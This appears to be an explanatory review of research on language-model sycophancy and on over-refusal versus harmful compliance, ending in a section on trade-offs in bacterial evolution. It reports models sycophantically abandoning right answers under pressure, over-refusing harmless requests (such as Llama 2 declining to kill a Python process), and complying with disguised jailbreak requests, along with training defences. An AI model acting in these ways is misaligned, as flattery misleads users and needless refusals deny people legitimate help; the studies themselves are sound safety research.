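Testing only whether the model resists misleading pressure would have hidden most of the damage from resist-only training. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues simply asked the 70-billion-parameter model whether it was sure, the original version's accuracy fell by 33 points, while the resist-only version's fell by 0.4 points. However, the resist-only version's accuracy before the challenge was only 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the original.

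They also studied how a balanced model decides whether to change its answer. For the 8-billion-parameter version, they could predict the decision with 96% accuracy. The only significant predictors were the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to compare two answers using its existing knowledge. That works for trivia it has partly learned, but might be less useful when a user brings evidence about something it has never encountered.

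### How many good hints does a hardened model reject?

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for over-correction by taking 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and adding a message in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Three models of about 7 billion parameters each, fine-tuned to disagree with users' false claims, accepted the right answer only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

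These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. The user offered no evidence and admitted to being unsure, so a model that ignored the hint wasn't clearly making a mistake. The comparison also lacks an acceptance rate for the original models without special prompting, so it doesn't show how much of the rejection came from the training. The closest substitute is the 60.9% to 75.2% acceptance rate of the original models when they were told to think step by step.

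The most useful part of the study is its comparison of methods. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results in percent were:

| Method | Right answer despite user's false claim | Accepts user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reasoning method | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards for each reasoning step | 50.3 | 79.6 |

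The first two rows show the expected trade-off, but the last method did best on both tests. That method rewards a model for its answer and for each reasoning step that reduces its uncertainty about the right answer. Beigi and colleagues take this as evidence that models need to learn to examine claims, because teaching them to be suspicious of users only reverses the original bias.

### Pressure and evidence in the same experiment

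Ma and colleagues' study is a better test of whether models update when they should, because its corrections come with evidence. They ran a two-turn test on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four datasets covering common misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

1. The model answers a question with no outside influence.
2. If the answer is right, the user proposes a particular wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The share of right answers that become wrong is the yielding rate.
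3. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a note supporting the right one. The share of wrong answers that become right is the updating rate.

They also repeated the third step with the note's content presented as the user's own opinion. This lowered the average updating rate by 7 to 15 points in all four models.

Before any extra training, models that yielded more to misleading pressure also updated more on valid corrections, but they differed much more in yielding than in updating. Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time on average and Qwen3-8B only 17.1%, while their updating rates were 60.7% and 53.7%. So one model can be far more resistant than another without being much worse at using evidence. However, the updating rates don't come from exactly the same questions, because the models got different ones wrong at first.

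Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep right answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. These are the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's rates, in percentage points, for the first and last kinds of training:

| Dataset and training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, resist only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact-checking, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
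| Mathematics, resist only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Mathematics, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| Little-known facts, resist only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Little-known facts, both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

In fact-checking, training the model only to resist misleading pressure reduced its acceptance of valid corrections by more than it reduced yielding to that pressure. Joint training, which taught the model to do both, removed nearly all of this harm. In mathematics, joint training made the model yield to misleading pressure more than before. With little-known facts there was no trade-off, because training only to resist also made the model better at accepting valid corrections. One possible reason is that a note about a little-known fact often states the answer outright, whereas the model may have to combine several statements to check a claim or work through a mathematical solution.

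Across four models, joint training improved every measure in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues call the other seven trade-offs, but they count any worsening, however small. For instance, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure on questions about common misconceptions, yielding fell by 26.6 points, but the result still counts as a trade-off because one of the two updating rates fell by 3 points. The test has 120 questions and the model initially gets a little over half of them wrong, so 3 points is about two questions.

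Qwen3-8B was the hardest model to improve. It already yielded little to misleading pressure, and training it to resist made it yield more on all four datasets. Because the training failed to increase resistance, this result does not show a trade-off between resisting misleading pressure and accepting valid corrections.

### Do frontier models show the same pattern?

Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence endorsing one option and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or the result of a lookup tool. The sentence endorsed a wrong option for the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the right option for the other half.

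Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 in a test that used only user suggestions, even though it was also far less likely to adopt the credible source's suggestion.

Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that adopted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones would adopt 50% overall. Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the suggestions from credible sources, so it adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 adopted 27%, so it adopted at most 54% of the right ones. Whether that is too few depends on how much weight a textbook's bare statement of an answer should get against the model's own answer.

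These comparisons are across models, so the differences might arise because models that are surer of their first answers ignore everyone more. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using instructions that mentioned only the user. The models then adopted both the user's answers and the credible source's answers less often. In the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

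This evidence about intervention suggests that simple instructions make a model less likely to change its answers in general. But the correlation doesn't show that yielding and updating fell by the same amount. If three instructions reduced yielding by 10, 20 and 30 points and updating by 1, 2 and 3 points, the correlation would be 1, and most developers would be happy with that trade-off.

Shapira and colleagues explain the link by treating factual sycophancy as a case where a model uses the user's opinion as evidence, as it would other information, but gives it too much weight. Models followed false claims more often when a credible source made them than when the user did, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Whether a model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer made little difference. If models agreed mainly to win approval, they should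 have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer.

### Shared parts inside the models

If the same internal components make a model give in to misleading pressure and accept valid corrections, an intervention on one behaviour would tend to affect the other. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron's reaction to a follow-up message moved a model towards or away from the right answer, separately for messages that applied pressure and messages that gave evidence. They then compared the 50 most influential neurons in each case. On the dataset of common misconceptions, the two sets shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, whereas two random sets of 50 would almost never share any.

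On average, both kinds of message changed the models' internal activity in similar directions. The cosine between the two average changes ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

Both analyses compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so some of the overlap may come from receiving any second message at all. A neutral follow-up would help to separate that effect from the effect of the message's content. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a cosine of 0.785 between two related directions, but withdrew the measurement because shuffling the labels gave values from 0.6 to 0.9. Lee defined the directions differently from Ma and colleagues, so this doesn't refute their result, but a high cosine alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

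Shapira and colleagues' pruning test is stronger because they changed the model and observed what happened. They ran it on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

1. They collected 512 cases in which a model gave in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt.
2. For each weight w in the network, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ on those replies. The loss is high when a reply is improbable, and the estimated change is −w · ∂ℓ/∂w. If w is 0.5 and the slope ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.2, the change is +0.1, so removing the weight should make yielding less likely.
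3. They protected the weights that mattered most for answering neutral questions and following ordinary instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of several billion.
5. They tested how the pruned model reacted to credible sources, which had played no part in the selection.

Pruning lowered Llama's rate of yielding to the user on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the rate at 57.4%. The pruned model did about as well as the original on general tests, including one that required it to learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples, so it could still use information in its prompt.

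But it had become less responsive to reliable sources. When the original model had a wrong answer and a reliable source stated the right one, the odds it gave to the right answer typically rose by a factor of about 460. After pruning, they rose by a factor of about 17. Qwen also became less responsive, but by a smaller proportion.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples of updating from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights selected in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the original sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1%. So the two behaviours share a substantial part of the weights they rely on, but apparently not most of them. The pruning method also did nothing to protect updating, and a version that did might find weights that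 matter mainly for yielding to pressure.

### What changes when a model has room to reason

Lee tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user objected and asked whether the model was sure, giving no reason. The model then wrote a reply of limited length before choosing its final answer. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In three settings, the results in percent were:

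| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
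| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

With longer replies, the models corrected many more of their mistakes and lost few or no additional right answers. The short limit mostly cuts models off mid-reasoning. Even at 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies were incomplete.

Lee also tested whether a single tendency to change answers lies behind both behaviours. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity just after the objection to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, its predictions were better than chance and added information beyond the model's initial confidence, but with long replies they added nothing. The internal activity was recorded before the reply began, so it didn't depend on the limit on reply length, and the difference must come from the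 reasoning in the reply.

### When does an objection help?

An objection with no evidence can raise or lower a model's overall accuracy. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after the objection, and k the share of its right answers that it loses. A share 1 − a of the answers is wrong at first, so corrections add (1 − a)c to accuracy and losses subtract ak:

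change = (1 − a)c − ak.

For Qwen3-4B on the general exam with long replies, a = 0.66, c = 0.432 and k = 0.136. The gain is 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 and the loss is 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, a net gain of 5.7 points. Out of 1,000 questions, the model changes about 147 answers from wrong to right after the objection and about 90 from right to wrong.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + k). Objections raise a model's accuracy if it starts below this level and lower it if it starts above. The break-even accuracy is 76% for Qwen3-4B. For OLMo-2-7B on the school science questions, it was 74.2%. That model initially got 76.6% right, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

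The rule is arithmetic, so it can't predict what will happen until someone has measured c and k. But it shows why stronger models need to be more resistant to empty objections. A model with the same two rates but an initial accuracy of 95% would lose 10.8 points, because it would have far more right answers to lose than mistakes to fix. To break even, it could lose no more than about 2.3% of its right answers.

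### Why the studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain the difference between Lee's results and the others. Ma and colleagues found trade-offs in models of about the same size as Lee's, and both studies included Qwen3-8B. Shapira and colleagues found that the two behaviours were linked in much larger models, and in the 2024 experiment acceptance fell most in the largest model. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models within a family yielded less, by up to 81.4%. It measured only yielding, so the larger models may have been better at telling valid corrections from misleading pressure, or they may have been more resistant to both.

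The kind of challenge probably matters more. Lee's user expressed doubt without naming another answer, which leaves the model to look for one. In the main tests by Ma and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, the user proposed a specific answer that the model could adopt. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared these two kinds of pressure on moral questions, using the same conversation without the user's objection as a baseline. The rankings of ten frontier models under the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than the baseline when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7.

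A model's resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to the other, and an even poorer one of its response to evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each existing benchmark fixes the content of the objection, the number of turns and whether the user names an answer, without testing how these choices affect the result.

Differences in reply length could also explain the disagreement well. Shapira and colleagues' prompts asked for only the letter of an option, which left no room for written reasoning. When Lee's models gave short replies, they also behaved as though a single tendency governed their responses to both misleading pressure and valid corrections. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found one model that reworked the answer under pressure and corrected itself, and another that abandoned right answers without showing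 any work.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer some evidence that added reasoning steps can reduce sycophancy selectively. They had models consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then if they ignored the user. On contested yes-or-no questions, this brought the user's influence close to zero in most of the six models tested, and they report that it didn't suppress responses to genuine evidence. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic worked less well and made some models worse. However, the reasoning steps made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with users, disagree even more.

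The objections in Lee's experiments contained no evidence, so the model corrected its answers by reconsidering the question. Lee's main attempt to reduce yielding added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which answered without written reasoning. This reduced the share of right answers lost from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. These results don't show that training against sycophancy is safe as long as replies are long. Testing that would require training a model against sycophancy, giving it good evidence against some of its wrong answers, and letting it finish its reasoning before it replies.

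## Does refusing harmful requests predict answering harmless ones that look similar?

Language models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless look-alikes too. Two large comparisons found a strong link. A third found almost none, partly because one model does badly on both kinds of request. Some models do well on both, so the trade-off is avoidable, but training a model only to refuse tends to make it refuse harmless requests as well.

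### Two ways to reword a request

Suppose a model correctly refuses to help someone shoplift. If the person asks for the same help in innocent-sounding words, the model should still refuse. But if a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should answer, because the request is harmless even though much of the wording is the same. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the shop owner example from OpenAI.

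These rewordings require opposite responses, like the mud and the altered digit on the speed-limit sign. Harmful compliance is producing unsafe content in answer to a harmful request, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless one.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes an absurd over-refusal by Llama 2. A user asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and the model declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

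### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it looks, and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless look-alikes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. Call the distance between the two averages the separation. The error rates for five invented models are:

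| Separation | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

The three models with a separation of 2 differ only in their thresholds, so a lower rate of one error comes with a higher rate of the other, and the two rates have a correlation of −0.96. A model with a separation of 3 is better at telling the two kinds of request apart and can make fewer errors of both kinds.

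Among the models whose threshold is halfway between the two averages, the correlation is +1. Across all five models, it is 0.01. The correlation is negative when models differ mainly in how cautious they are, and positive when they differ mainly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they differ in both ways, the correlation can be zero, even though each model would face a trade-off if a developer moved its threshold.

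The separation can be estimated from a model's two error rates, using the probit scale from the comparison of image classifiers:

separation = probit(1 − harmful compliance) − probit(over-refusal).

When both error rates are 16%, this is 1 − (−1) = 2. The estimate is rough because real models don't reduce a request to a single score, and even if they did, the scores might not be normally distributed.

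### Two studies that found a strong link

Cui and colleagues built their test by rewording harmful requests:

1. A language model wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence.
2. The same model rewrote each one into five requests that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe.
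4. The safe ones became a set of 80,000 harmless prompts, and the rest went into a harmful set, from which the benchmark uses about 600.

They also selected about 1,000 especially hard harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Across 32 models, refusal rates on these prompts and on the harmful ones had a rank correlation of 0.89. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the sizes of the gaps.) The errors are refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones, so the two error rates have a rank correlation of −0.89.

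The way Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts may have strengthened this link. In an example calculation where 10% of prompts are harmful before the vote, they estimate that 1.8% of those that pass are still harmful. The true share should be lower, but 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts would be 1,440, more than the whole hard set. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones, so the harmful prompts that passed the vote could be overrepresented in the hard set. A cautious model would then lose marks for some correct refusals.

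Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the trade-off. The March 2023 version refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The GPT-4 models refused a similar share of the harmless prompts, between 7% and 13%, but many more of the harmful ones. They seem to have been better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as having a different threshold for refusing.

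Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a similar link with newly generated prompts, which the models can't have seen in training. They report a rank correlation of 0.836 between a model's safety score and its over-refusal. The scores they list for all 24 models give a slightly lower figure, about 0.77. Six of them are:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
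|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than GPT-4o on both tests, so the link is far from perfect. The individual scores may also be unreliable, because another table in the same paper gives much lower safety rates for several models, such as 13.5% instead of 85.5% for Gemma-3-27B. Using the lower rates changes the correlation only slightly, to about 0.78.

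The trade-off also appears among models from the same developer. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model responded safely to 93.8% of harmful prompts and answered 96.3% of harmless ones. The largest responded safely to 85.5% of harmful prompts and answered 99.7% of harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues found that the large model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content.

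The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones also seems to appear across topics. Models refused harmless prompts about hate and discrimination most often, at 16.3% on average, compared with 3.3% for illegal activities. On harmful prompts, hate and harassment had one of the lowest rates of unsafe responses, about 8%, while illegal activity had 15% to 17%. Models may have a lower threshold for refusing some subjects than others.

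### A study that found almost no link

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and had other language models judge more than 7 million responses. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. They conclude that knowing a model's refusal rate does essentially nothing to help predict whether it will produce harmful content.

Four of their models show how this can happen. The error rates come from OR-Bench, and the last column uses the formula above:

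| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. One answers much fewer harmful requests but refuses many more harmless ones, which makes the correlation between the two errors more negative. Airavata is worse than Qwen-2.5-7B on both errors, and pairs like this make the correlation more positive.

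Airavata and Qwen-2.5-7B also show that models don't have to trade off refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Airavata refuses two in five harmless requests and still complies with more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B makes very few errors of either kind, and it has about as many parameters as Airavata, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

### Why the studies disagree

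A sample of 21 models is too small to show that there is no link. The usual way to put a range around a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is −0.032 and the standard error is 1/√18 = 0.236, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.49 to 0.43. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is roughly −0.46 to 0.41. A moderate link in either direction is therefore possible, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between −0.03 and −0.84.

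Much of the result depends on one model, Airavata. Across 19 of the 21 models, the correlation on OR-Bench is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.41 without it. A real model shouldn't be excluded just because it is unusually bad, but a correlation that changes this much is a poor summary of the other models. The other two studies used rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values. For the same 19 models, including Airavata, the rank correlation is −0.34.

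Harmful compliance was also too rare to separate many of the models. Ten of the 19 had rates below 1%, and five gave no harmful responses, though over-refusal among those five ranged from 0.2% to 10.4%. The more cautious of these might be safer on harder prompts, but this test couldn't detect that difference. Deniz and colleagues' prompts separated models much better, with safety scores from 51.7% to 99.4%.

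The choice of judge is a further problem. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The over-refusal rates they measured had a correlation of 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. If the judges' errors are random, independent and similar in size, they would weaken a correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance by a factor of about √(0.990 × 0.356) = 0.59, so a true correlation of −0.84 would look like −0.50. The judges' low correlation on harmful compliance may also be partly due to how little the models differed.

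One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the two judges had disagreed to see which was more reliable. The researcher reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50. In *SSP-Bench*, by contrast, two judges ranked the models almost identically on safety (rank correlation 0.968), although one was much more lenient.

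The studies also define a safe response differently. Cui and colleagues measured refusals, so they don't count harmless advice in response to a harmful request as safe. Al Hasan and Biswas do, which could weaken the link between safety and refusing. But Deniz and colleagues also count such responses as safe and still found a strong link, so the definition can't be the main explanation.

Error rates depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Llama-2-7B refused 87.4% of Cui and colleagues' hard set but 10.4% of the harmless prompts in the audit, which seems to have used the full set of 80,000. The choice affects the ranking of the models less. Of five models that appear in both studies, the same three Llama and Gemma models over-refused most in each.

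The mix of models probably matters more. Most models in the audit have 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from developers with very different resources for safety training, so they may vary more in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two studies include many commercial models that had extensive safety training. If these models are about equally good at telling the requests apart, they differ mainly in how cautious they are. Differences in general skill can hide a trade-off between image classifiers in the same way.

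### Telling a model to be safe

To see how refusals change within a single model, Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the hard harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

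The GPT-3.5 result is almost exactly what moving a threshold would produce. The instruction raised refusals from 62% to about 97% on harmful prompts and from 13% to about 68% on harmless ones, while the estimated separation stayed at about 1.4. It made the model more cautious without making it better at recognising harm. Most of the defences that Cui and colleagues tested against disguised harmful requests also raised both refusal rates.

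### Adding harmless look-alikes to safety training

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared training on harmful requests alone with training that also included harmless requests framed to look suspicious. They used two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

1. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests and collected 64 responses to each.
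2. Three judges voted on whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses measured how hard the request was for that model.
3. They kept the requests that produced both harmful and safe responses, a little under half of the total.
4. They trained the model on the harder half of these, each paired with one of its own safe responses.
5. In another version, they alternated these requests with an equal number of suspicious-looking harmless ones, each paired with a response in which the model had not refused.

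They also ran both versions with a random half of the requests instead of the harder half. In the table, both kinds of test prompt in the first two columns of results come from the same collection, WildJailbreak, and the last column again uses the formula for separation:

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, suspicious framing | Over-refusal, plain requests | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
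| 8B, none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| 8B, harder half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| 8B, harder half plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| 8B, random half plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |
| 3B, none | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
| 3B, harder half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 1.0 |
| 3B, harder half plus harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% | 1.4 |
| 3B, random half plus harmless | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 1.4 |

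After training only on harmful requests, the models almost never complied with them, but they also refused most harmless requests that looked suspicious and many that didn't. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the harmful examples caused most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a shift in the threshold for refusing doesn't fully explain the change.

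Adding harmless look-alikes undid much of the damage and increased harmful compliance by only 2 to 6 points. But neither model ended up better overall than before training. The 8B model trained on the random half had almost the same separation as the untrained one, so training had mostly replaced harmful responses with unnecessary refusals. A developer might still prefer this, since a harmful response can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

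Models trained on the harder half complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on the random half, but they also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Someone comparing the two only on safety would choose the harder half and miss the increase in wrongful refusals, which was 19 points for the 8B model.

### Training a model to respond consistently

Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain version. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which a model refused a plain harmful request but answered a disguised version of it. They then used two training methods. One trained the model to give its original refusal to the disguised request. The other trained the model's internal activity at the end of the disguised prompt to match its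 activity for the plain one.

On one set of harmful requests, training on outputs cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's harmful compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%. These are the averages over two harmful and two harmless test sets:

| Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Training on internal activity had little or no effect on over-refusal, but the model still complied with many more harmful requests than it did after training on outputs. Training on outputs made the model refuse substantially more harmless requests, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain because the harmless sets contained only 191 prompts in total. Its estimated separation between harmful and harmless requests was still better, at 2.3 compared with 1.5, so it seems to have done more than make the model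 refuse more requests of every kind.

Every training example in this experiment ended in a refusal, as in Gupta and colleagues' training on harmful requests alone. Irpan and colleagues didn't try to prevent over-refusal, and expected that adding suitable harmless prompts would reduce it. They chose the final version of each model by a score that combined both kinds of error. Some settings they didn't choose improved safety less but also increased over-refusal less.

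Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed how the model learns. Training on outputs normally uses fixed responses collected in advance. In their method, the model writes its own response to the disguised request at each step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, rates how likely each token is. The loss for a token is

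log(probability given by the model) − log(probability given by the frozen copy).

The loss is high when the model writes something the copy would be unlikely to write in response to the plain request. So if the copy would refuse, training makes the model more likely to refuse too.

They then trained a separate attacking model against each version and tested it on harmful requests it hadn't trained on. Against three untrained models, the attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of these requests. The success rates were 17%, 12% and 0% after training on fixed responses, and 0%, 1% and 0% after the new training.

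Over-refusal could have increased a lot without affecting these rates. With fixed responses, gpt-oss-20b reached 0% but also fell from 90.6% to 6.8% on a mathematics test, so it may have been safe only because it could barely answer anything. Han and colleagues report that it over-refused much more than the version with the new training, which scored 88.4% in mathematics, but they give no figures for the difference. Without both error rates for each model, it isn't clear how much of the extra safety came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

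### Warnings instead of refusals

Some requests call for an answer with a warning. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues trained models to mention relevant dangers that the user hasn't asked about, such as the risk of choking when a parent asks for a toddler's recipe with whole cherry tomatoes. They gave the frozen copy the safety fact and an instruction to help without refusing, but gave the model in training only the question.

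The test for over-refusal used harmless questions on the same subjects and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it passed across the safety facts. Two of the three models scored at least as well after training as before, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The training set-up included an instruction to help, but in the cherry tomato example the trained model still explained the danger and declined to give a recipe.

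## Do organisms adapted to one stress cope with the opposite one?

Organisms that adapt to one stress often cope worse with the opposite one, but many populations lose nothing, and some improve in both conditions. In two large experiments on bacteria, more than half of the lines that adapted to one temperature extreme became less fit near the other. But pond microbes that evolved in warmth grew about as well in the cold as those that had evolved there, and fruit flies from a warm environment tolerated cold better than flies from a cool one. Most of this evidence is about prediction under intervention, because biologists can often compare a population with its own ancestor.

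### How an evolution experiment works

In experimental evolution, researchers let organisms adapt in the laboratory and measure what changes. Bacteria are well suited to this because they can go through 2,000 generations in a year. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Start several separate populations from one known ancestor, and freeze some of the ancestor for later.
2. Keep the populations in one environment, such as a cold incubator, for many generations. Mutations arise by chance, and cells that grow faster in that environment leave more descendants.
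3. Compare each population with the ancestor in the same environment. The change is the direct response to selection.
4. Compare them again in a different environment. The change there is the correlated response.

Researchers often measure fitness by having evolved and ancestral cells compete in one flask for a day, then counting both. Relative fitness is the number of times the evolved cells doubled divided by the number of times the ancestral cells did. If the evolved cells doubled 6.6 times and the ancestral cells 6 times, the relative fitness is 1.1. If both started in equal numbers, the evolved cells would then outnumber the ancestral cells by about 1.5 to 1.

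A correlated response is a trade-off only if the population ends up less fit than its ancestor in the second environment. Suppose evolution in the cold raises a population's fitness there from 1 to 1.2, and its fitness in heat from 1 to 1.1. The population is now better suited to cold than to heat, but this is not a trade-off because its fitness in heat also rose. In *Hunger Artists*, Wenger, Piotrowski and colleagues (2011) note that trade-offs are hard to demonstrate partly because the ancestor may be unknown or unavailable. Microbiologists can avoid this problem by freezing a sample of the ancestor and thawing it later for comparison.

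### Bacteria in the cold and in the heat

In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) kept 24 lines of *E. coli* at 20°C for 2,000 generations, then tested them at 40°C. These temperatures are near the lower and upper limits of the range where the original ancestor could sustain itself.

Average fitness rose by 0.118 at 20°C and fell by 0.094 at 40°C. Fifteen of the 24 lines lost a statistically significant amount of fitness at 40°C, eight showed no significant change, and one became fitter. The researchers hadn't expected any line to improve at 40°C, so they repeated that measurement with twice as many trials and got the same result.

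Adapting to the cold reduced fitness in the heat on average, but lines that gained more at 20°C did not lose more at 40°C (correlation 0.006). The line that gained the most at 20°C (0.291) had no significant loss at 40°C, while the line that lost the most (0.478) had gained 0.185. Across the finished lines, fitness at 20°C was also only weakly correlated with fitness at 40°C (about −0.25), and with so few lines that could easily be chance.

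The experiment also shows that the measured effect of adapting to cold depends on which ancestor a line is compared with. Before going into the cold, the lines had spent 2,000 generations at various temperatures from 32°C to 42°C. One line from 37°C already had a fitness of only 0.616 at 40°C, relative to the original ancestor, before it went into the cold, and it ended the experiment at 0.608. To avoid attributing such earlier losses to the cold, Bennett and Lenski compared each line with its immediate predecessor.

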